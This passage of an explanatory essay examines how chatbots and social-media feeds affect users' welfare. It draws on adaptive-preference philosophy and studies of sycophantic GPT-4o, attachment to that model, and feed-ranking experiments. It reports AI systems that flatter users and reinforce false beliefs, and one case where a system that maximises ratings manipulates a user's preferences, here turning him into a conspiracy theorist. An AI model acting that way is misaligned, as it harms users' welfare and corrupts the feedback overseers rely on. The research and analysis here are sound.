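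*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that Flourish, a well-being app for students, slightly reduced their loneliness and increased their sense of belonging. The researchers included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiastic users. Zhao and colleagues studied general-purpose assistants, so the two findings don't conflict.

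### Asking later and checking outcomes

When a harm becomes obvious with time, the simplest check is to ask users again later. A company could ask a sample of people who had sought advice about a conflict whether, a month later, they had followed it and were still on speaking terms with the other person. Cheng and colleagues' participants might have given different ratings by then. No single delay suits every effect. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and autonomous than the other group, but the difference did not appear until two weeks after they could use it again.

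Later surveys also have a nonresponse problem. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from an online research panel, and about 95% of their participants responded again after a few weeks. In the Character.AI study, most of the original group did not respond to the follow-up a year later.

Asking the students in Turkey later wouldn't have helped much, because they misjudged their learning even after taking the exam. A company that sells a chatbot to schools needs to test what students can do without it. Measuring AI's effect on loneliness calls for a comparison group. Zhao and colleagues asked people how lonely they were and used random assignment to estimate how much AI had contributed, so participants didn't have to work out whether ChatGPT had made them lonely.

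Rare harms need a targeted search. A company that followed up 500 Claude conversations at random would expect to find 0.4 with a severe risk of false beliefs, and would need about 132,000 to find a hundred. It could instead use software like that used by Sharma and colleagues to pick out risky conversations, then ask those users and a random comparison group what had happened since. Some people would find it intrusive to be asked about a conversation they thought was private, so the company should ask for permission in advance.

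Follow-up satisfaction surveys are least likely to help users who still believe that Claude uncovered a conspiracy against them. If the company asked a month later how satisfied they were, some would probably give an even higher rating than before. Asking whether they had lost a job or cut off their family would be more informative, but either can happen for good reasons, so someone would still have to compare the belief with the evidence.

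## Do users' standards shift to fit what the system gives them?

Asking users again after a month can correct a rating they gave too early, but only if they still judge by the same standard. By then the product may have changed what they expect from advice, entertainment or companionship. Philosophers and economists have long studied a similar problem among people who have learned to expect very little. They use the term **adaptive preference** for a preference or standard that has shifted to fit a person's options.

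### Sour grapes and the widows of Singur

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good measure of how well a society serves them. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, then by his own account he loses nothing by going without. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, because the fox doesn't notice his preference changing and thinks he has discovered that the grapes are sour.

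In a health survey carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, which is more a matter of personal judgement than illness is, 45.6% of widowers and no widows gave that answer. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so the economist Amartya Sen took the gap as a sign that they had come to regard poor health as normal. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987), he argued more generally that people who accept an unequal place in the family may not see their own losses as losses.

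The survey answers alone can't prove this, since the two groups may have differed in age or actual health. But later Indian surveys found the same pattern. People in Kerala reported illness much more often than the national average, and people in Bihar much less often, although people in Kerala live longer. Better schools and clinics probably teach people to notice illness and to expect treatment for it.

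In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum applies Sen's argument to women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She had always found the abuse painful, but she seems to have seen it as something women have to put up with. Only after leaving did she come to think of it as a violation of her rights. Her standard had adapted even though she never liked the abuse. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about their situation. They then became much more discontented, so the programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

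### When adapting is reasonable

Adjusting your preferences to what is possible can also be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and come to prefer it without deceiving herself. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. He distinguishes these from preferences like the fox's by whether the person still endorses them after thinking about how they arose. But that endorsement may also be a product of adaptation. Vasanti might have endorsed being resigned to her situation before she left it, so the test is more convincing when people have some experience of the alternative.

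In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against assuming that deprived people can't judge their own lives. A woman who eats last may know that she is hungry, and may be giving up food to keep the peace in a household she can't afford to leave. Her values may be sound even though her options are bad. Khader is still suspicious of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. She wants development workers to identify these preferences by talking to the people who hold them.

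People also learn to like good things. Someone who hated olives at ten and loves them at thirty hasn't lowered her standards. Elster suggested checking whether a change in preference reverses when the options do. For example, a woman might move from the country to the city and come to prefer city life. If she would soon prefer the country again after moving back, she has only adapted to where she lives. If she would still prefer the city, she has probably learned something about city life.

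### A product that changes the people who rate it

A company's product can help create the standard by which users rate it, whereas the researchers in Singur didn't cause the widows' low expectations and had nothing to gain from them. The company uses its users' ratings to decide what to release or how to train the next version. If one version of a chatbot makes people easier to please, it will score higher and an ordinary A/B test will favour it, even if nobody intended that.

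Let $u(P)$ be the rating a user would give to a policy $P$ (a way for the system to behave), and let $u'(P)$ be the rating they would give after the system has changed them. The table uses invented ratings out of five for a chatbot that gives advice. The "no chatbot" ratings show how well the user thinks life goes without one.

| Standard | No chatbot | Frank chatbot ($A$) | Flattering chatbot ($B$) |
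|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, before any flattery | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| $u'$, after weeks of flattery | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

By the original standard the frank chatbot is better, and by the new one the flattering chatbot is better. An A/B test long enough for flattery to change people would compare 4.0 from the frank group with 4.5 from the flattered group. The difference between those scores has two parts:

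$$u'(B) - u(A) = \underbrace{[u(B) - u(A)]}_{-1.0} + \underbrace{[u'(B) - u(B)]}_{+1.5}$$

The service has become one point worse by the standard users started with, but the shift in their standard has added 1.5 points to their reported satisfaction. The company sees only the total, a gain of half a point. Random assignment doesn't help, because the two groups start with similar standards that become different during the test.

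Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in a general model. A person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how they evaluate the system's actions, and those actions can change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

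The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose flattered users keep their old standard for two weeks and then switch to the new one, so their weekly ratings are 3, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and so on. The frank group gives 4 every week. After four weeks the frank version is ahead by 16 points to 15, but after twelve weeks the flattering version leads by 51 to 48. A company that ran the longer test would pick the version users would have rejected at the start, even though longer tests usually protect against misleading early results.

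Always using the original standard would favour the frank chatbot here, but it also has problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's original standard would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

They also propose a more cautious test. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as having the system do nothing, by every standard the person could come to hold. In the table, the frank chatbot passes because it beats having no chatbot by both standards. The flattering one fails because users would at first have preferred no chatbot. But if flattered users rated life without a chatbot at 3.0 instead of 2.0, the frank version would fail too, and only inaction would pass. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this will often happen.

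The numbers also aren't enough to tell which standard is right; someone has to look at what changed in the user, and how. Imagine a music service that plays jazz to someone who dislikes it at first, and another that sticks to his old favourites. He could give them exactly the ratings in the table, yet most people would think the jazz had done him some good. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing an example's story but not its mathematics can make the system's influence seem desirable.

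### When flattery raises the bar for friends

A chatbot can make people think less of something they already have by giving them an easier version of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this in five studies with 3,075 people in total. The studies that involved conversations used versions of GPT-4o. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, while a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides.

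In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions, then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and a control group had none. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. People in the neutral group felt that others understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points,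 but in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, which fits their explanation that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from everyone else.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive but not strong. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed significantly on only one of the four main outcomes, how inclined people were to ask the chatbot for advice rather than friends and family. People in the sycophantic group didn't feel significantly less understood by others. The advice they received was also more self-focused, so some may have followed it and had worse conversations, in which case their lower satisfaction would be an accurate report. If their standards did shift, a company that surveyed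 only satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed the loss, because it appeared in how people rated their friends.

In the last study, another 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice. Because they had exchanged only a few messages with each version, many users apparently already prefer agreement before weeks of flattery could influence them. A company could cater to that preference without changing anyone's standards.

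### Support that people hadn't chosen

If people come to like only products they already wanted, their ratings may just reflect who signed up. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, separated the effect of preferring an AI from the effect of using one. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their answer. People rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for the AI.

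Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared both among people who had originally wanted the AI and among those who had wanted a person. Most of it came from people who tried talking to a person and wanted to do it again. In that group, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to the AI, the share barely rose, since about 68% had already chosen it beforehand.

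The people who changed their minds had probably learned something. After the chat, people rated human listeners as much less judgmental than they had expected, and those who got the AI rated it as more supportive than expected. If they changed their minds because they had been wrong about a stranger or a chatbot, their new preference is better informed. But five minutes isn't much experience, and a pleasant chat with an AI is little evidence of what relying on one for a year would be like.

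Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
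|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT but hardly changed, so the shift seems to depend on what people talked about. Learning can explain why more people became willing to confide in an AI. But the ten-point fall in willingness to confide in a human looks more like a change in standards than learning, because people learn nothing new about their friends by talking to ChatGPT. However, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose and didn't track whom they actually turned to.

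### Did wanting and liking come apart?

People can also go on wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens in some addictions. If chatbots had this effect, return visits would stay high while enjoyment fell, and retention would be an especially poor guide to welfare. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal.

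In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed and were about the same for both. A company that compared the versions on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warm ones.

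Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt at the end of conversations. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week, somewhat faster with the warmer versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Relationship-seeking versions made people more interested in future AI companionship but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

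On average, wanting and liking diverged, though individual results were more mixed. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less. That last group is the worrying one, but it would have been larger, about 28%, if wanting and liking were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. Some people in the cold groups also wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it. For people who also had emotional conversations, the estimate was one for every 11, compared with people who had political conversations with a colder model.

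Sadness at a goodbye is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people feel it when leaving good friends. For the largest group, who both liked and wanted the chatbot more, growing attachment may have been a reasonable response to something they enjoyed, though it didn't make them measurably healthier.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an overly flattering update to the older model. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One user wrote that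 other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. That figure may understate demand for the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, and most people counted in the total may not have been able to choose it. But thousands of protest messages can't show what a typical former user thought, because those who had moved to a newer model and liked it had no reason to write.

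There is a good case that OpenAI produced this attachment. The company had designed and trained a warm, agreeable model, and the experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that such behaviour can increase attachment within four weeks. Someone who came to need the model's approval in this way might fail Sumner's autonomy condition. But many of these users were better informed than people who rate a single answer. They had used GPT-4o for a long time, could compare it with newer models, and could read plenty of criticism of its flattery. A clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and said that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. That grief would be real even if the company had caused the attachment, which is a reason to warn and help people whatever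 the company decides about the model.

The strength of the protest doesn't show which description is right, because people can be equally upset about losing a bad habit or a good companion. A company could learn more by randomly giving new users either a warm model or a plainer one for two months, then letting everyone try both without labels. If each group preferred the model it was used to, exposure would have created much of the preference. If both groups preferred the warm one, people would probably have wanted it anyway. Existing users could take a similar blind test after a few months away from GPT-4o. They would need to try both models again because losing interest in GPT-4o by then wouldn't prove that the attachment had been unhealthy; they might have adapted to the newer model.

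Users' reasons matter too. A novelist who says GPT-4o writes better dialogue is making a claim that she and others can check by comparing passages. Someone who valued it for honest support could reread his old conversations, including those where it praised a bad plan, and say whether he still wanted it back. This is close to Bruckner's test, except that the user has better information. In the spirit of Khader's work, the company should also ask what alternatives users have. A lonely man who can't get a therapist may know exactly what a chatbot can't give him and still be right that it is the best company available at two in the morning.

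None of these checks would show whether he was better off with the model. To find out, researchers would need to compare users' loneliness, sleep and time with friends before GPT-4o's retirement and several months after it, ideally alongside a similar group who had kept access. If people who lost the model were doing better by the summer, their protest would have been a poor guide to their welfare. It would have been a good guide if they were still lonelier, even if the company had created the attachment.

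## What have experiments on recommender feeds found when satisfaction is compared with other measures?

Researchers have tested recommender feeds by asking people about individual posts, reordering their feeds for months, and paying them to stay away. These studies give good reasons not to rely on engagement alone. Survey answers often did better than engagement, but ranking posts by those answers also removed posts from the other political side. In one of the largest recent experiments, people reported slightly worse experiences with feeds that made them slightly less hostile to the other party.

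### Chips, salad and longer visits

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, making content more tempting without otherwise changing it makes visits longer but less valuable, because users keep watching on impulse after they have had enough. But tempting content is often better in other ways too. A funny video is harder to stop watching than a dull one, and also more enjoyable. They compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl. If it held salad, the host should probably refill it, but if it held potato chips, the guests may be hoping someone takes it away.

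A small invented case shows how both things can be true of one app. Suppose that the user wants 10 items per visit on average, and that the time each item takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. After any item, impulse carries the user on with probability $p$. More tempting content is also better, so each wanted item is worth $1.2 + 0.4p$. The user then watches an average of $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items at the end of a visit, and the visit's net value is

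$$10\,(1.2 + 0.4p - 1) - \frac{p}{1-p} = 2 + 4p - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Pull of impulse ($p$) | Items per visit | Unwanted items | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.84 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | User stops opening the app | – | – |

As $p$ rises, the wanted items improve at a rate of 4 and the number of unwanted items grows at a rate of $1/(1-p)^2$. The two rates are equal at $p = 0.5$, where the user benefits most. Visits keep getting longer until $p$ reaches about 0.84, so a platform that wants longer visits will raise it to that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for content of this kind, maximising visit length leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

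Visits get longer both before and after the best point, so the company can't tell from their length when it has passed that point. A survey would help, because the unwanted items all come at the end and users could say that the last video wasn't worth their time. But a yes-or-no survey would mislead the company in a different way. At $p = 0$ every item is worth the user's time, and at $p = 0.5$ one in eleven isn't. The survey score would fall from 100% to 91% while the value of a visit rose by half, because a "yes" doesn't show how much better the other ten items had become.

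### What a click leaves out

Engagement can also be a poor measure of welfare for users who never choose impulsively. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items, and the user picks one or neither. Engagement is how often the user picks an item. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. If fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by offering only popular items, so it never identifies the fans.

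The alternative is to offer one item of each type at first, then drop the niche items for users whose choices suggest they aren't fans. A platform that values only the next choice would lose 10.6% of its engagement by doing this. A platform that values each interaction only 1% less than the one before would lose 0.12%, and its users' average benefit would be 53.4% higher.

These figures come from a calculation rather than from real users, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on Besbes and colleagues' assumption that niche items have an average value of zero. Under that assumption, the rarer the fans are, the more they must love the items. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item has to be worth 99 to each of them to balance the −1 for everyone else. Somebody who loves obscure jazz probably doesn't value it 99 times as much as other people value a hit single. The underlying problem is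 still real, because a platform that counts clicks gives the same credit to a video that someone mildly likes as to one that starts a lifelong hobby. Star ratings are better, but the five-star maximum still limits how much of that difference they can record.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

The best direct comparison of engagement with what people say they want is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate the emotions each tweet expressed and the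 emotions it made them feel, and to say whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, participants also said whether the tweet was hostile to one side and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen differed from the most recent ones.

| Measure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
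| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm's choices left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring people back.

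Anger alone doesn't show that the ranking harmed anyone. Someone who reads about a corrupt official may be glad to know and think anger is the right response. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but their participants might have chosen to follow angry accounts. In this study, both sets of tweets at least partly reflected whom people followed, and people could also say directly whether they wanted the tweets. Among political tweets, they preferred the ones the algorithm hadn't chosen.

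Twitter had kept a group of users on a mostly chronological feed since 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. Judged by use, ranking would seem a huge improvement, but by users' own answers it was barely an improvement overall and made things worse for politics.

### The cost of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile, and it made readers happier.

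However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides also did not differ significantly from those they reported after reading Twitter's ranking. People would probably have been more satisfied with this feed, but it might have made it easier to believe that only their opponents are hostile.

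Impulse can't explain this, since people gave these answers deliberately in a survey. Milli and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Perhaps, on reflection, people are embarrassed to prefer their own race but comfortable preferring their own party.

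The researchers got better results with a small change to how the feed broke ties. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first version had broken ties at random. When the researchers instead favoured tied tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less hostility, and readers no longer saw extra content from their own side. This method uses a judgement that isn't the user's own, but only to choose between tweets the user scored equally, so the feed does just as well by the user's own answers.

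The results come from one platform, Twitter, during one period before it became X. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to rate many tweets they would normally have scrolled past. The results for the third feed are the least certain, because Milli and colleagues built it from about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already chosen. People may dislike hostile tweets from the other political side and still welcome polite ones, but this small pool may not have contained many polite ones. Twitter itself could have searched a much larger pool.

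### "Worth your time" and "good for the world"

In 2020 Facebook ranked political posts on a live feed by predicted answers to the "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People had only said which posts were worth their time, without having to identify false ones, but the posts that scored badly included more of the misinformation. Engagement would have been a worse guide, since an analysis by BuzzFeed had found that half of Facebook's most engaging posts about the 2016 election were misinformation.

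The test was a success for item-level surveys, but a limited one. 88% of the misinformation views remained, and two weeks is too short to know whether the improvement lasted. People can also find a false story worth their time, especially if they believe it. The result doesn't show whether the people who saw less misinformation were better off, though they were presumably at least a little better informed.

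Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world". People said yes less often for the 1–2% of posts with the greatest reach than for the average post, and were more likely to call them "bad for the world". These posts would have looked like Facebook's best if judged by views alone. Mark Zuckerberg had described a similar pattern in 2018, writing that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even if they say afterwards that they don't like it.

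Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that changes in survey wording, such as asking whether something is "good for the world" instead of "Did you like this?", often produce significantly different answers. For example, someone might love a cruel joke about a celebrity and still say that the world would be better without it. Asking about the world could therefore help identify harm to people other than the reader, but the answer is weaker evidence about the reader's own welfare.

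Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the survey wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Several platforms have tested wordings this way, and an innocuous question can help a company justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. This may be a sensible way to find a useful signal, but the agreement between the answers and the existing measures isn't independent evidence. The same is true when a company keeps a survey because it predicts return visits.

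### A month later and two years later

Early changes in engagement can reverse later, as happened when YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and when Facebook gave some users fewer quality filters. The filters that mattered most at Facebook were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts. A plausible explanation is that most people fall for misleading headlines several times before they learn to distrust the feed, so the company gets extra clicks at first and loses visits later.

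Early results can also show the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. In one Facebook experiment, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 3% less time on Facebook after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. In a separate experiment in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The experiments involved different users in different years, so their lengths may not explain the whole gap.

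The fact that people use a chronological feed less doesn't show that it is healthier. In the 2020 experiment, untrustworthy sources' share of what people saw was 70% higher with the chronological feed than with the normal ranking on Facebook, and 20% higher on Instagram. The companies' normal rankings include quality filters as well as predictions of engagement, and a simple chronological feed has neither, so experiments that compare the two can't show what engagement ranking does by itself.

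Engagement is a better measure over longer periods because people have longer to notice that a feed is wasting their time, but it still doesn't measure how much they benefit. In the invented case above, users return just as reliably after a visit worth 0.1 as after one worth 3. Even a ten-year test would therefore identify only content bad enough to drive people away, and would miss people who stay despite being worse off.

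### Paying people to stay away

The most direct way to test whether people benefit from using a platform is to have some of them stop. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this before the 2020 US election, five extra weeks away from Facebook slightly improved people's emotional state, and the result for Instagram was smaller and less certain. Seven earlier experiments had kept people off social media for at least a week, and the largest had about one-twentieth as many participants as the election study. Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow helped run that earlier experiment, and *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports its results.

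Before the newer experiment, the researchers asked people what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts, and enrolled only those willing to do it for $25. On average, these people felt slightly better without the platforms, even though they had wanted to be paid to leave them. An economist who judges welfare by people's choices would say that the platforms benefit them by up to $25 a week, while a hedonist who judges it by the survey would say that the platforms do them a little harm.

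The payments and the survey answers may both be accurate. People want things from Facebook other than a good mood, such as news of a cousin's illness, and might reasonably want to be paid to miss that news even though reading it makes them sad. A person who leaves while others stay also misses what they post, so people may ask for money to leave a platform that they would rather nobody used. Or people may overestimate how much they would miss Facebook. The experiment can't determine which explanation is right, but it shows that neither daily use of an app nor the price people put on it is enough to establish that it makes them happier.

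The improvement for Facebook, 0.060 standard deviations, is small. In the same sample, Republicans' emotional state was 0.48 standard deviations better than Democrats' after adjustment for other characteristics, a difference eight times as large. A different index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The effects on some people may be larger than the average. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so they need confirmation.

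Allcott and colleagues also tracked some participants' phones. People who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved most of it. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about the benefits of spending that time offline. Earlier experiments had relied on participants' own accounts of how they used the time, which hadn't made this clear.

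Two features of the design could have biased the results in opposite directions. People in the long-deactivation group were due $125 more than the others, which could have cheered them up. But the final survey asked about the past four weeks and ran for two weeks after people got their accounts back. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks with the platform and two without it, which would make any benefit of deactivation look smaller. The study also left out people who would have needed more than $25 a week to deactivate. They may include those who benefit most from the platforms and those who find them hardest to leave.

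Despite these problems, the experiment is much better evidence than a correlation between use and mood. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones, in no consistent direction. A platform that compared the self-reported happiness of its heavy and light users could therefore wrongly conclude that it was helping or harming them.

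### Five new rankings for six months

Stopping altogether shows what a whole platform does to people, but a company usually needs to know whether a different ranking would be better. Researchers outside the companies can now test this with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used one to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

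- move constructive posts and comments up, such as those showing compassion or reasoning;
- do the same and also move insults and outrage down;
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to find valuable;
- add news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

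The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it grows on average in two and a half years in the United States.

Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise on X is surprising if the company had already found the ranking that keeps people there longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and good for business.

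The researchers also asked about people's experiences on social media over the previous two weeks and combined the answers into an index. The new rankings lowered this index by 0.038 standard deviations, meaning people reported slightly worse experiences. The effects differed between rankings, as these three examples show.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive up, insults and outrage down | −0.042 | No significant change |
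| Credible news added | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

A company that chose its ranking by reported experience would have rejected the added news, even though it did as much as any other ranking to reduce polarisation. Stray and colleagues don't know why people's experience got worse. News is often depressing, and posts that contradict what people believe can be unpleasant. New posts from accounts people don't follow may also have displaced posts they valued. If the news was merely uncomfortable, the lower score isn't a strong reason to remove it, but if it replaced posts from friends, people had a good reason to complain. They also got little measurable benefit in return, since the extra news didn't significantly improve their news knowledge.

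The ranking that moved insults and outrage down seems a better option because it reduced polarisation without a detectable loss in experience. But a loss could have gone undetected in one group of 1,400 people, and Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this ranking's effect on polarisation and that of the ranking that only moved constructive posts up.

The researchers found no effect of the new rankings on how often people said they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, so none of the rankings is a clear success or failure by this measure, the closest to welfare. The experiment could detect a change of 0.038 in reported experience. If answers about well-being vary about as much as answers about experience, it would probably have detected an effect the size of leaving Facebook for five weeks but missed an effect of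 0.01.

The fall in polarisation is also less certain than it may look. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, and other experiments have found similar effects, which is reassuring. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

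Related experiments have had mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ranked posts expressing hostility to the other party lower on X and reduced polarisation by 2.1 points in ten days. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but none on affective polarisation. Meta's experiments in 2020, which included removing reshared posts and showing less from like-minded sources, didn't change affective polarisation either. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026), a controlled online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues found that simple changes to the algorithm choosing what people saw could make their beliefs more accurate and less polarised. The results seem to depend more on what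 a new ranking promotes than on whether it is an algorithm.

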